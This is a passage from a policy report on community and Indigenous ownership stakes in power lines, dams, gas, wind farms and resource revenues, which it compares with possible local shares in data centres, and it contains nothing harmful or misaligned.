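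Suppose a power line costs $250 million, close to the scale of the Chatham to Lakeshore line. Ontario's rules treat 40% of the cost, or $100 million, as the owners' money, and the First Nations buy half of that for $50 million. The regulator allows a return of about 9%, which is $4.5 million in the first year. Customers also pay back a fiftieth of the investment each year, which gives the First Nations another $1 million. Their income starts at $5.5 million and falls by $90,000 a year as the line's book value declines.

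If they borrow the entire $50 million and repay it in equal instalments over 30 years, the outcome depends almost completely on the interest rate:

| Interest rate | Yearly loan payment | Left in the first year | Total left over 30 years | Income first falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, with a guarantee | $2.9 million | $2.6 million | $39 million | Not until year 30 |
| 7%, without one | $4.0 million | $1.5 million | $5 million | Year 18 |
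| 9%, without one | $4.9 million | $0.6 million | A loss of $20 million | Year 9 |

The rates are illustrative, but a gap of three percentage points between a government-backed borrower and a small one with no credit record is realistic. In this example, the gap is worth $34 million over 30 years. After that, the First Nations would own their half free of debt and receive about $39 million in total income over another 20 years.

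An owner that borrows at 9% to buy a stake earning 9% gains nothing from the first year's return. Much of the benefit that Indigenous communities get from buying into regulated power lines therefore comes from cheap credit, which a government provides by taking on the risk.

That risk is small for a regulated power line, because its cost is shared by all the grid's customers. A pipeline is riskier, because demand for gas might fall before the owners have repaid the loan. A data centre with one tenant would be riskier still. If the tenant left after 15 years and the government had guaranteed a 30-year loan, taxpayers could have to cover the remaining payments.

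### Dams, gas wells and coal

No regulator guarantees owners of power plants and fuel a return. The Confederated Salish and Kootenai Tribes of Montana have received income from the same dam as landlords and later as owners. A private utility built it on their reservation in the 1930s and paid them rent. In 1985 the tribes negotiated the right to buy it 30 years later, and they did so in September 2015 for $18.3 million, after arbitrators rejected the seller's much higher price. They became the first tribes in the United States to own a major hydroelectric dam, and they renamed it Séliš Ksanka Ql̓ispé.

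The tribes paid only about one year's rent for the dam, which has a capacity of about 200 megawatts. That rent, which they gave up by buying the dam, had reached nearly $20 million a year. The dam produces about 1.1 million megawatt-hours in an average year. At $25 per megawatt-hour, a common wholesale price in the region at the time, it would earn about $27 million before running costs, and the tribes could easily have ended up with less than before. At $60, it would earn $66 million. The purchase replaced a safe income with a variable one. It also gave the tribes control, within the limits of the dam's federal licence, over a river they had fished for centuries.

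The Southern Ute Indian Tribe, in Colorado, has made the most money. Its reservation lies on the San Juan Basin, one of the richest gas fields in the country, and for decades outside companies drilled there and paid royalties. In 1974 the tribe stopped granting new leases while it learned what the gas was worth. In 1992 it founded its own gas production company, Red Willow, with about $8 million and began buying back leases on its land. It then took 51% of a company that gathers gas from the wells and pipes it to market.

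The Southern Ute tribe has only about 1,500 members, and its businesses and investments have been worth billions of dollars. It lost a major claim in 1999, when the US Supreme Court ruled that its ownership of the coal under some land did not include the gas inside the coal. It was lucky in its geology and timing, as gas prices rose sharply after 2000. But other tribes with rich deposits have done much worse, and the Southern Ute kept their investment businesses separate from the tribal government's daily budget, which made it harder for politicians to spend the capital.

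The Navajo Nation's coal company shows how an owner can lose control of a business it owns outright. The Nation, whose reservation covers parts of Arizona, New Mexico and Utah, created the Navajo Transitional Energy Company in 2013 to buy a mine from the multinational BHP Billiton for $85 million. The mine's main customer was the Four Corners power plant. The purchase protected jobs and royalties, but the Nation also took on clean-up liabilities that BHP was glad to leave behind.

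In 2019 the company bought three more mines in Wyoming and Montana from Cloud Peak, a bankrupt producer, and became one of the largest coal producers in the United States. Many Navajo leaders learned of the purchase only after the company had agreed to it. President Jonathan Nez then refused to let the Nation back the bonds that regulators require to pay for restoring mined land. The Nation owned all of the company's shares, but the directors had committed it to a declining industry in two distant states without asking it first.

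The Navajo Nation has also hosted a power plant without owning any of it. The Navajo Generating Station, a 2,250-megawatt coal plant near Page, Arizona, belonged to several utilities and the federal government. The Nation collected rent for the site and, with the neighbouring Hopi Tribe, royalties on the coal. In 2017 the owners decided to close the plant because electricity from gas had become cheaper, and they shut it in November 2019.

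The Nation lost something like $30 million to $50 million a year. The Hopi, whose government had depended on the coal for most of its budget, were hit much harder. Hundreds of people lost their jobs, most of them Native American. Thousands of Navajo homes had no electricity throughout the decades of generation. The utilities agreed to pay the Nation about $110 million over 35 years, or roughly $3 million a year, mostly for land that their equipment still occupied.

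Ownership would not have saved the plant. The Navajo company seriously considered buying it but gave up in March 2019, when it could not agree with the sellers on who would bear the clean-up costs. If it had bought the plant, the Nation might have kept the jobs a little longer and then been left with a loss-making plant and the bill for demolishing it. But if the Nation had owned a minority stake in earlier years, it would have received part of the profits while the plant was cheap to run.

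### Why some owners do better than others

The sociologist Stephen Cornell and the economist Joseph Kalt have studied this question since the 1980s. They argue that self-government matters more than natural resources, and that tribes do best when they make their own decisions, have stable courts, keep politics separate from business, and use a form of government their own people regard as legitimate.

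*Where's the Glue?* (2000) compares nearly 70 reservations and finds that those with an elected chief executive or a parliament tended to have better economic results than those governed by a general meeting of all adults. It attributes the exceptions to culture. The White Mountain Apache in Arizona and the Oglala Sioux in South Dakota had similar constitutions, drawn up under the same federal law. According to the paper, this form of government suited the Apache, who were used to strong single leaders, but failed the Sioux, who were not.

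The comparison is suggestive, but the sample is small, and prosperity may itself produce better government. *Forced Coexistence and Economic Development* (2014), by the economist Christian Dippel, provides a cleaner test. In the nineteenth century the US government put some bands that had always governed themselves separately onto a single reservation, often for reasons that had little to do with their economic prospects. Dippel finds that those reservations are about 30% poorer today than others, even after allowing for the bands' earlier political traditions, and he attributes the gap largely to political conflict. His finding supports Cornell and Kalt's emphasis on legitimate government, and it suggests a risk in creating a new body to hold shares for several communities.

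Since 1975, tribes have been able to take over work that the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs used to do for them, including managing forests. *Bureaucrats and Indians* (1994), by Matthew Krepps and Richard Caves, compares dozens of tribes that took over different amounts of the forestry work. Krepps and Caves found that tribes that took over more of the skilled work cut more timber with the same number of workers and sold it at higher prices. Krepps estimates that full control could raise output by as much as 40% and prices by about 6%.

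The likely reason is that the tribe keeps the money from a good sale, whereas a federal official's salary does not depend on it. Tribes owned both kinds of forest, so the gain came from control rather than ownership. The study's main weakness is that tribes chose whether to take over management. The most capable ones probably went first, which would make self-management look better than it is. The study also measured timber and income, not the health of the forests.

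Unlike those tribes, most shareholders own part of an asset that somebody else manages. Morongo's stake, Westcoast and Hydro One's half shares all work this way. That seems tolerable where a regulator fixes the return, because a poor manager can do only limited damage to it. Who manages the asset matters much more in an unregulated business like a dam or a gas field.

Ownership can also be too divided to be useful. *Fragmented Ownership and Natural Resource Use* (2021), by Bryan Leonard and Dominic Parker, examines this problem in the Bakken, an oilfield partly under the Fort Berthold reservation in North Dakota. From 1887 the US government broke up many reservations into family plots, often of 160 acres. On Fort Berthold, some land now belongs to the tribes as a whole, some to private owners, and some to the heirs of the original families, who may number in the dozens for a single plot.

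A modern oil well runs sideways for up to two miles and drains about 1,280 acres, the area of eight 160-acre plots, so the company drilling it has to reach terms with the owners of all eight. Leonard and Parker compared neighbouring areas with similar oil beneath them and found that companies drilled later and less where ownership was more divided. Large blocks belonging to the tribes had an advantage because one government could sign for the whole area. They conclude that dividing the land cost the reservation's owners a good part of the income they could have earned from the boom.

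The evidence comes from one oilfield during one boom, and it measures how quickly companies drilled, not how well the owners lived. Some families may have welcomed the delay. Drilling on Fort Berthold also brought heavy traffic, spills and crime, which affected people whether or not they had oil under their land.

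## What happened where wind and solar developers had to share ownership with neighbours?

Denmark, the German state of Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania and South Africa have all required wind or solar developers to offer people nearby a share of their projects. None of these schemes produced much local support or quick income. Danish shares appealed mostly to people who already liked the wind farm, and the government switched to payments in 2020. In South Africa, most of the dividends went to lenders for the first seven or eight years. Scottish communities that own whole wind farms have done far better, earning more than £100,000 a year per megawatt, although these communities are unusual. Neighbours seem to like turbines more when they own them, but none of the 2026 survey experiments on data centres discussed below tested ownership.

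### Denmark offers neighbours a fifth

Danish neighbours formed wind cooperatives in the 1980s and 1990s, long before any law required shared ownership, and by about 2000 more than 100,000 households held shares. Then turbines grew larger, commercial developers took over, and objections became more common. The Promotion of Renewable Energy Act, in force from January 2009, was meant to restore local ownership.

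Anyone building a turbine at least 25 metres tall had to offer 20% or more of the project to local adults at cost price. People living within 4.5 kilometres had first claim on up to 50 shares each, and other residents of the municipality could buy what was left. A share represented about 1,000 kilowatt-hours of yearly output and typically cost 3,000 to 4,000 kroner, so 50 shares would cost between €20,000 and €27,000. Buyers took the same risks as the developer.

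Few households have that much to invest in a single wind farm. Johansen's *Wind farm acceptance for sale?* analysed answers from almost 2,000 people, collected in 2015 while the government was inviting bids for wind farms just off the coast. The scheme's appeal varied with age and gender, and only people with spare cash could take part. Most of the likely investors already supported the planned wind farms. The survey recorded interest rather than purchases, but it suggests the offer did little to win over opponents.

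Jørgensen, Anker and Lassen interviewed people living near Danish wind projects for *Distributive fairness and local acceptance of wind turbines* (2020). They found that the share offer and the payments that went with it had little effect on acceptance, and that some residents saw them as attempts at bribery. Developers objected to having to sell a fifth of a project at cost after carrying all the risk of getting permission for it.

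In June 2020 Denmark replaced developers' duty to offer shares to neighbours with a yearly bonus for households within eight turbine heights of a new wind farm. Each household receives the income from a few kilowatts of the farm's capacity, tax-free. The government expected the bonus to be about 5,000 kroner, or €670, in a normal year. To earn as much from shares paying 5% a year, a household would have to invest about €13,000. Households pay nothing for the bonus and cannot lose money on it, but it varies with the farm's income and gives them no vote.

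Municipalities also get a one-off payment. *From NIMBY to PIMBY*, a guide from the Danish green industry's promotional body, State of Green, gives a range of €1,700 to €22,000 per megawatt and describes the 20% offer as still in force. State of Green's *A renewable transition in harmony with people and nature* gives a figure of €40,625 per megawatt for onshore wind and says developers offer shares only "in some cases".

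Voluntary local ownership still works in places. Resonans' *Winds of change* describes a 15-megawatt test turbine near Lemvig, on the west coast, owned by 2,800 local shareholders. The turbine's promoter says it got its permit in seven months and drew no formal complaints. He credits community ownership and may be right, but he is not a neutral source. These shareholders also bought into a local project from the start, while the 2009 law offered people a minority share in a project that a developer had already decided to build.

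### A German law that few people used

Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, a windy and fairly poor state on the Baltic coast, adopted a version of the Danish rule in 2016. Developers must put each new wind farm into its own company and offer at least 20% of that company to residents and municipalities within five kilometres. A share may cost no more than €500, which addresses the complaint that only the well-off can buy. Developers can instead propose a yearly payment to the municipality and a savings product for residents.

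A wind company challenged the law in Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, arguing that it violated the freedom to carry on a business. In March 2022 the court agreed that the interference was serious but held that climate protection and a secure electricity supply justified it. It objected to only one of the law's disclosure duties. The judges found it enough that the state's legislators could reasonably expect shares to make people accept wind farms, and did not require evidence of this effect.

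That reasoning would not easily apply to data centres. The court accepted a burden on wind developers because more wind power serves the climate, but data centres use electricity. A German state that wanted to force data centre owners to sell shares would probably need to cite a different public interest.

The law seems to have created very few shareholders. Developers could choose the simpler substitutes, the law exempted projects that were already far along, and legal problems with the state's regional plans delayed new wind farms for years. Since 2021, federal law has let developers pay nearby municipalities up to 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about €30,000 a year for a modern 6-megawatt turbine. Several other states have since made such payments compulsory, and generally treat shares as one option among several.

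### South Africa's borrowed shares

South Africa has bought most of its wind and solar power through auctions that began in 2011, and every bidder must give local communities at least 2.5% of the project's shares, usually held by a trust. Oxpeckers' *#PowerTracker shares a bright side of renewables* counts more than 135 trusts, with an average stake of 9.1%. Daily Maverick (2025) puts the usual stake between 2.5% and 5%.

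The trusts had no money, so they borrowed. A study led by Zoheb Khan found that dividends were the only income of every trust taking part, and that all or most of this money went to lenders for the first seven or eight years. The wait left trustees "demotivated and communities apathetic", according to Engineering News' *Long delay in dividend flows to renewables-linked community trusts impeding effectiveness* (2021). Even state-backed development lenders could charge more than 15% interest, according to The Conversation's *How the rollout of South Africa’s renewable energy plan is failing communities*.

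Suppose a trust borrows 100 million rand to buy shares that pay 18 million rand a year, and uses every dividend to repay the loan. At 10% interest, it will clear the loan in about eight and a half years, close to what Khan observed. At 15%, it will need almost 13 years. The projects sell their power under 20-year contracts, so at the higher rate the trust would have only about seven years of income to spend before the contract ran out.

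The same auctions also require each project to spend at least 1% of its revenue on local development. This spending works like a royalty and starts in the first year of operation, even if the trust still owes money. A community waiting for its dividends could therefore see some benefit early on, but as a recipient of the company's spending rather than as an owner.

Community trusts can still have problems after they repay the loan. The Conversation describes elected trustees whose disagreements meant that little or no work got done. Appointing outside professionals avoids this, but residents may see them as illegitimate, and some of these trustees have never visited the communities they serve. *Reform needed as community trusts fail to benefit local people* (Mashele, 2025) adds that the trusts cannot invest or acquire assets. If so, they have no obvious way to turn 20 years of dividends into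 something that outlasts the power station.

Some money has reached people. In 2023, twelve years after the programme started, the trust attached to the 75-megawatt Letsatsi solar plant began supporting a local education group. The trust paid for equipment and for training in a maths programme, according to *Community trusts are greening the future*, an article from the South African foundation DGMT.

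### Scotland's community wind farms

Some Scottish communities own the whole wind farm. Aquatera's *A comparison of the financial benefits* (2021) compares nine of these farms with four private ones. The community farms returned an average of £170,000 per megawatt a year, according to *Community-owned wind pays communities 34 more than private* (2021), a summary by Point and Sandwick Development Trust, the community body that commissioned the comparison. Commercial farms normally make a voluntary payment of £5,000 per megawatt a year.

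CLES (2026), a think tank that promotes local ownership, gives newer figures for two separate groups of four farms. It takes the first group's profits from published accounts and relies on the second group's own figures for payments to communities.

| Wind farms | What the figure measures | Per megawatt each year |
|---|---|---|
| Nine community-owned (Aquatera) | Returns to the community | £170,000 |
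| Four community-owned, 20.7 megawatts (CLES) | Profit after tax, 2022 to 2024 | £130,569 |
| Four others, 13 megawatts (CLES) | Payments to the community over three years | £261,723 |
| Commercial farms | Recommended voluntary payment | £5,000 |

Commercial wind farms often pay communities less than they should. Community Land Scotland's *Blown away* calculates that the highest payment from a community-owned farm is nearly 83 times what commercial farms actually pay, which implies that commercial farms pay about £3,150 per megawatt. The Ferret's *Communities were promised a share of Scotland's wind boom* reports the industry's reply that many projects run on tight margins and higher payments could send developers elsewhere. Slee (2015) notes that almost none of the gain from wind farms with outside owners reaches local households.

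However, ownership alone does not explain a gap this large. A commercial farm's payment costs the community nothing, while a community that owns a farm has invested, borrowed and taken the risk that it fails. A megawatt of onshore wind costs very roughly £1.5 million. If the community supplied a quarter of that from its own funds and grants, an ordinary 8% return would account for £30,000 of the £130,569. The accounts also cover 2022, when British electricity prices hit records, and many older community farms receive a subsidised price that the government closed to new projects in 2019.

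Selection makes the comparison even harder, because it includes only communities that managed to build a wind farm, and very few have. Midlothian View's *Report highlights the imbalance of who benefits from the green energy boom* puts their share at 0.5% of projects in the Highlands and Islands. These communities tend to have strong wind, land that residents had already bought from a private estate, and volunteers who stayed with the work for years. A community picked at random would probably earn less, and the averages leave out places that spent money on a scheme and never got it built.

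Even so, these corrections are far too small to close the gap. The four farms with published accounts average about 5 megawatts each and make some £676,000 a year. A commercial developer paying the recommended rate would have to build 135 megawatts nearby to pay the community as much.

Minority stakes compare much less well. If a commercial farm earned the same profit per megawatt, a community with a 5% stake would receive about £6,500 per megawatt, barely more than the voluntary payment and less than the £12,500 that Highland Council has proposed. A 20% stake would bring in £26,000, before the cost of buying it.

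### Does ownership win people over?

In the best-known comparison of similar places, also in Scotland, Charles Warren and Malcolm McFadyen surveyed about a hundred people on the island of Gigha, where residents own three small turbines, and on the nearby Kintyre peninsula, where commercial companies own the wind farms. Their *Does community ownership affect public attitudes to wind energy?* (2010) found the islanders more positive, although people in Kintyre were not generally hostile. Fabian Musall and Onno Kuik found a similar difference in 2011 between two towns in Saxony, one with a stake in its turbines and one without.

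Both comparisons have the same weakness as the Scottish income figures. The people of Gigha bought their island in 2002 and chose to put up the turbines themselves, so they may have been enthusiastic about the turbines before they owned them.

A *choice experiment* avoids some of this by asking people to choose between invented projects whose features the researchers vary. In one that Kristina Ek and Lars Persson ran in Sweden in 2014, respondents would accept a higher electricity fee for wind farms that the local community wholly or partly owned, or that returned part of their revenue to the community. In Switzerland, Vuichard, Stauch and Dällenbach (2019) found that a tax paid to the municipality tended to be more popular than a chance for individuals to invest, which fits the Danish experience.

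A say in planning can matter too. In a 2009 choice experiment on the Greek islands of Naxos and Skyros, Alexandros Dimitropoulos and Andreas Kontoleon found that residents cared more about how officials made the decision, and whether the site was a protected area, than about the number or height of the turbines. Ben Hoen and colleagues published a survey in 2019 of 1,705 Americans living within five miles of a wind turbine, of whom 57% viewed their local project positively and 8% negatively. Those who thought the planning process had been fair were more positive, but people who like a wind farm may also remember the process more kindly, so the survey cannot show which came first.

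Offering money can reduce support for a project. In 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked more than 300 residents of a Swiss region whether they would accept a nuclear waste store that the government was considering there. About 51% said yes. When the interviewers added a yearly payment worth thousands of dollars per person, support fell to 25%. When they raised the offer to those who had refused, only one person changed their mind. The likely explanation is that people had been willing to accept the store out of civic duty, and the payment made them see it as a sale.

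Heatmap reported that residents of Hazle Township made much the same complaint, comparing the $10,000 on offer to a bribe. The source of the money seems to matter. In a postal survey about a wind farm, Walker, Russel and Kurz's *Community Benefits or Community Bribes?* (2017) found more support among people who learned that government policy provided for the payments than among those who thought the developer had volunteered them. A legal right to a share, like Denmark's, should therefore arouse less suspicion than a private offer made during a planning dispute, though Jørgensen and colleagues found that Denmark's still arouses some.

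### What people say they would take for a data centre

Several American surveys have estimated how much money it would take for people to accept a local data centre. The University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) polled more than 3,200 adults in June and asked the 2,642 who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, the same as in Heatmap's poll, but 22% wanted more than $1 million. The amount rose with income, from $10,000 for households earning under $75,000 to $50,000 for those earning over $150,000.

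A share would probably not match even the median. A free 5% stake in the 300-megawatt campus described earlier pays each resident about $480 a year for 15 years, worth about $5,000 today at a 5% discount rate. Someone who worries that the tenant might leave would value it at less.

The $10,000 is a rough figure. For *Beyond the single binary choice format for eliciting willingness to accept*, Fanghella, Fezzi and colleagues (2025) worked with a large energy company to ask residents what payment they would want for a wind farm in their municipality. The answers of people who named their own figure did not agree with those of people who said yes or no to a set sum. Heatmap also let people name their own figure.

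Yes-or-no questions about lower taxes produce much more support. In a January 2026 poll by the Democratic pollster David Shor, 31% supported new AI data centres in their community and 44% opposed them. When he added that property taxes would fall by 10%, support rose to 59% and opposition dropped to 18%. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, objects in *Support for Data Centers in Shor Supply* (2026) that Shor took the idea of a large tax cut from Loudoun County, which no other county resembles.

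Loudoun poses another problem for Shor's case. The county collects a lot of tax from data centres, yet in 2025 voters in a state district that lies about half in the county elected a Democrat who had campaigned against data centres. Zhang and Siddiki, in *Data centers' neighbors weigh in on how to manage them*, likewise report that people in northern Virginia, who have lived beside data centres for years, are resisting new ones. These residents also have more data centres around them than anybody else, so their opposition may have more to do with crowding than with money.

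E&E News' *What do people know about data centers?* describes a poll in which support for a local data centre halved when it would add $10 to monthly energy bills, and opposition reached almost 60% at $50. Cheaper power is popular as a benefit, but the polling on it is harder to interpret. Rewiring America (2026), which campaigns for electric homes, cites a Yale poll in which 74% of registered voters would require data centres to pay for solar panels and insulation in local homes. Nevada Public Radio's *A new study shows public opposition to data centers could change* (2026) describes the same 74% as people who would be "more supportive" of data centres. These claims differ, because someone can want a developer to pay for solar panels and still vote against the data centre.

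Rules may move opinion about as much as money does. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters in which 57% opposed a data centre with no AI-specific rules, and opposition fell to 38% when safety rules were attached. The institute campaigns for such rules, and poll questions that mention only a policy's benefits usually overstate support for it. The drop still suggests that some opponents are worried about what happens inside data centres.

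A randomised experiment supports that reading. Cole (2026), in *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers*, asked 809 American adults about a facility within 10 miles of their home, randomly assigned to be a data centre, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. Warehouses were the most popular, followed by nuclear plants, data centres and landfills. Acceptance depended largely on whether people expected the facility to benefit their town, and they expected the least benefit from data centres. They also thought data centre developers were the most likely to break promises or hurt the community to get ahead.

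An ownership share could help with the first problem because it sends money to the town. It might do little for the second, because the town would have to trust the same developer to report the profit honestly and pay it out.

Heering and Voeten (2025), in *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, asked Germans to judge hypothetical data centres that differed in several ways. People strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones, and the effect was large even compared with that of a substantial rise in electricity prices. The experiment shows that people care who runs a data centre, but it did not test whether they care about neighbours owning shares in one.

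The UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes another randomised experiment, with four conditions, on which kinds of company investment Americans prefer. Yang and Woo (2026), in *Public acceptance of data centers in South Korea*, designed a survey of about 1,000 people that sets environmental and health worries against cash compensation, heating from the building's waste heat, libraries and recreation centres. Both studies are about how a developer should spend its money. A direct test of ownership would offer some people $480 a year in cash, others a share expected to pay the same, and a third group a share with a seat on the board.

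## What have places gained from a share of oil and mining money?

Places that receive a share of oil and mining money have usually gained much bigger public budgets but only slightly better services. In Brazil, towns with offshore oil reported spending far more but gained little from it. Results from Peru and Colombia are mixed, with some gains in jobs and living standards. A few places kept part of the money as capital. Shetland's charitable trust turned £81 million of oil payments into £377 million while also paying for local services. In Papua New Guinea, the state cancelled a trust's 63% stake in a huge copper mine in a single day, but could not reach the $1.35 billion the trust had already saved abroad.

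### How the money comes back

In most countries the minerals underground belong to the state. A national government therefore collects the royalty or mining tax, and a formula in law sends part of it back to the area that produced it. The economists cited below studied these formulas:

| Country | What the government collects | What goes back | Who spends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil (offshore oil) | A royalty of up to 10% of the oil's value | About a quarter of the royalty goes to the municipalities facing the field and their neighbours | Mayors |
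| Peru (mining) | Income tax on mining companies | Half of the tax | Mayors and regional governments, mostly on building projects |
| Colombia, before 2012 | A royalty of 8% to 25% of the oil's value | About 80% to the departments, municipalities and ports that produced or shipped it | Mayors and governors |
| Colombia, after 2012 | The same | About 20% directly to producers by 2015, and most of the rest to funds for all regions | Local governments, once a joint committee approved each project |

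In Brazil, $1 billion of oil from a field with a 10% royalty would bring the nearby municipalities about $26 million. In Peru, when a mine pays $100 million in income tax, $50 million goes back to its region, but only $5 million of that goes to the district where the mine stands. The rest of the province gets $12.5 million, the wider department $20 million and the regional government $12.5 million. Unlike Brazil's royalty, this money stops if the mine makes no taxable profit.

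### Brazil's missing services

Brazil's offshore fields are unusually useful for studying the effects of oil money separately from those of the industry. The law extends municipal boundaries out to sea along fixed lines, so a coastal town can become rich because of the angle of its shoreline. Many of these towns have no oil workers and no pollution.

Caselli and Michaels (2013), in *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?*, compared municipalities that produced different amounts of oil. Those with more oil collected more revenue and reported spending more on public services. But household surveys and official records showed that infrastructure, welfare payments and household incomes rose much less than the reported spending implied, and in some cases did not rise at all.

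Some of the money may have been stolen, or spent on projects that were badly planned or took years to finish. In the 2009 version of the paper, Caselli and Michaels used news reports and federal police records to show that very large oil output led to more alleged crimes involving mayors. Joana Monteiro and Claudio Ferraz, who relied on the same lines at sea, found that oil towns hired more public employees without improving health care or schooling. Their mayors were much more likely to win re-election in 2000, just after royalties had jumped, but the advantage disappeared at later elections, apparently because voters had noticed how little they were getting.

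The best evidence on corruption comes from ordinary federal transfers, which rise in steps with population, so a town just above a threshold gets noticeably more money than an almost identical town just below it. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2012) compared such towns and found that larger transfers caused more corruption and attracted less educated candidates for mayor. They measured corruption using federal audit reports on towns chosen by lottery. A 10% rise in transfers increased the share of towns with serious violations by about 7 percentage points. In a summary for Bocconi University, Todesco adds that larger transfers also made sitting mayors more likely to be re-elected, even when they stole more.

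These transfers were not oil money, though the mayors faced similar temptations. Residents can still gain when officials waste part of the money. *The political resource curse*, a VoxEU article by the economists who did the corruption study, acknowledges that larger transfers may still improve services. It cites work by Stephan Litschig that used similar thresholds from the 1980s. Litschig and Kevin Morrison later estimated that about 20% more spending per person raised literacy by 4 percentage points and cut poverty by about the same amount.

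### Peru's uneven boom

The half of Peru's mining tax that goes to mining regions, known as the *canon*, grew more than tenfold between 2004 and 2007 as metal prices rose sharply. Many small municipalities then had more money than their few engineers and accountants could handle.

Arreaza and Reuter (2012), in *Can a Mining Windfall Improve Welfare?*, compared municipalities before and after the boom and found no significant difference in public services between those that received canon money and those that did not. Maldonado and Ardanaz (2023), in *Natural resource windfalls and efficiency in local government expenditure*, looked at how much public service each of 1,836 municipalities delivered for its money between 2001 and 2010. Those with the largest windfalls used them more efficiently, while those with modest ones became less efficient. One possible reason is that voters watch a mayor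 more closely when everybody knows the town has become rich, so a modest windfall is easier to waste unnoticed. Most of the data centre agreements described earlier would bring modest windfalls.

A later study, *Resource Windfalls, Public Expenditures and Local Economies* (Bancalari and Rud, 2024), found more encouraging results in municipalities that had no mine but received money because they were in the same region as one. Between 2006 and 2018, the transfers led more people to look for work and raised private employment, earnings and the share of formally registered jobs. These towns did not have a mine's wages or pollution, so the gains must have come from the public money. The longer period may explain part of the difference from the earlier studies, because roads and water systems take years to plan and build.

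People near a mine can also gain from what the company buys. Fernando Aragón and Juan Pablo Rud found that incomes around Yanacocha, a large gold mine in northern Peru, rose as the mine bought more from local workers and suppliers. They ruled out the canon, the mining tax revenue shared with local governments, as the cause. A working data centre employs few people and buys its most expensive equipment from global suppliers, so a host town should expect to gain much less this way.

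### Colombia compares royalties with taxes

*Sources of Revenue and Government Performance* (Martínez 2016) found that in Colombia, extra property tax revenue improved several basic services, while extra oil royalties did much less. Property tax revenue there rises when officials update the register of land values, on a schedule that has little to do with how well a town is run, and royalties rise with the oil price. Martínez's explanation is that voters pay attention to money they pay themselves.

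Tax from a data centre would probably work more like a royalty in this respect. Although it is legally a property tax, one distant company pays it, and residents never see the bill. If Martínez is right, a county that collects $40 million from a campus may face less scrutiny than one that collects the same sum from households.

Before 2012, about 80% of Colombia's royalties went to places with around 17% of the population. Juan Carlos Echeverry, then finance minister, wanted to spread the money across the whole country. A constitutional amendment in 2011 and a law in 2012 cut the producing regions' direct share and put the rest into funds for regional projects, science, pensions and savings. Committees of national, departmental and municipal officials now had to approve projects before any money was released.

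After Colombia redistributed its royalties, municipalities that lost royalties collected more local tax, though not enough to make up the loss, according to *Spreading Jam Across the National Toast* (Álvarez, Castañeda and Hofstetter Gascón, 2025). Municipalities that gained royalties collected less tax, which indirectly benefited taxpayers but left total municipal income about the same as before. *The impact of administrative efficiency on Colombian municipalities' fiscal effort* (Collazos-Ortiz and Schakel, 2024), a study of 1,078 municipalities between 2006 and 2017, found that producing areas with efficient administrations made more effort to collect tax after the reform.

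Gallego, Maldonado and Trujillo (2018) examined how the reform affected households, and the published version reports better living standards. That supports the case for outside control of projects, but the reform changed the formula and the controls at the same time, so it is hard to know how much each contributed. Producing regions resented losing the money. A second reform in 2019 and 2020 raised their direct share to 25% and let them approve many of their own projects again.

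### Shetland's oil fund

Shetland, a group of Scottish islands with about 23,000 people, had the best harbour near some of the largest North Sea oil fields, but never owned any of the oil. After companies found oil in 1971, the county council asked Parliament for special powers to buy land compulsorily, run the harbour and keep the income separate from its ordinary budget, so that central government could not cut its grants in response. The oil industry, some landowners and the Conservative government opposed the bill, but it became law in 1974 under Labour.

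*Shetland, Community Benefit, and the Energy Transition* (Gear and Wills, 2024) describes three agreements that the council then negotiated with the oil companies. One provided about £81 million in "disturbance payments" by 2000. Another let the council build and own the tanker jetties with the companies' money, and charge a small sum on every barrel that crossed them. The third gave the council a formal say over the Sullom Voe oil terminal, without owning shares in it, through a joint body with legal powers over the terminal's building, operation and eventual demolition.

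The disturbance payments went into a charitable trust, which invested them and is now worth £377 million, or about £16,000 per resident. The trust pays for leisure centres, arts and heritage. It could spend 4% of its value, about £15 million, each year without using up the capital. But Shetland received a tiny fraction of 1% of the value of the oil that passed through, and the money did not end hardship. In 2021, 47% of households had less than a widely used minimum income standard, and Shetland has the highest rate of fuel poverty in Scotland.

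The islands' bargaining power did not last. When oil prices were low in 1995 and 1996, the companies threatened to load oil straight onto tankers at sea. The council didn't know whether they meant it, but agreed to halve the terminal's rent, reduce port charges and end the disturbance payments, then worth about £3 million a year, by 2000. Its later deal for a neighbouring gas plant combined a fixed rent of £550,000 with a levy on output. The levy brought in £745,000 in 2018 and £3,000 in 2020.

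### How Shetland lost its half of a wind farm

The trust's next venture was a real ownership stake. From 2007 it was due to own 45% of Viking, a giant wind farm planned with the energy company SSE. Local business owners would hold another 5%. Lenders would provide most of the community's share of the cost and could claim only the wind farm if it failed, so the trust's other money would be safe. Gear and Wills give the forecasts made in 2008:

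| | The 2008 plan | The result |
|---|---|---|
| Trust's interest | 45% of the company | A percentage of revenue |
| Community money needed | About £31 million | About £10 million |
| Borrowing for the community's share | About £350 million | None |
| Trust's yearly income | £18 million on average | Up to £2 million |
| Income per resident | About £790 | Up to £87 |

Many islanders disliked the scheme, and the Scottish government received 2,736 objections and 1,114 letters of support. Opponents fought it in court until 2015. The delay left the project without a guaranteed price for its electricity, so the trust could not be sure of covering its loan payments. In May 2019 the trust gave up its right to invest further in exchange for a "preferred" yearly return. An opponent of the wind farm told Shetland News (2019) that this was the "end of the much trumpeted 'community' wind farm".

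SSE could afford to build without a guaranteed price, and in June 2020 it announced that it was ready to invest £580 million on those terms. The trust's chairman later told Shetland News (2022) that matching SSE would probably have been inappropriate for a charity anyway. SSE won guaranteed prices in 2022 and 2023, but by then it was too late for the trust to rejoin.

The trust's new position is closer to a royalty than a share. It will receive an undisclosed percentage of revenue for 25 years, according to Shetland News' *Charitable trust could earn as much as £2 million from Viking investment* (2025). At most, £2 million a year on £10 million would be a 20% return, but the trust waited well over a decade for its first payment. At 5% interest, £10 million would have grown to roughly £20 million over 14 years, and £2 million a year on that is about 10%. That is a decent result, but the 2008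 forecast may never have been realistic, since the early design was for 600 megawatts and SSE built 443.

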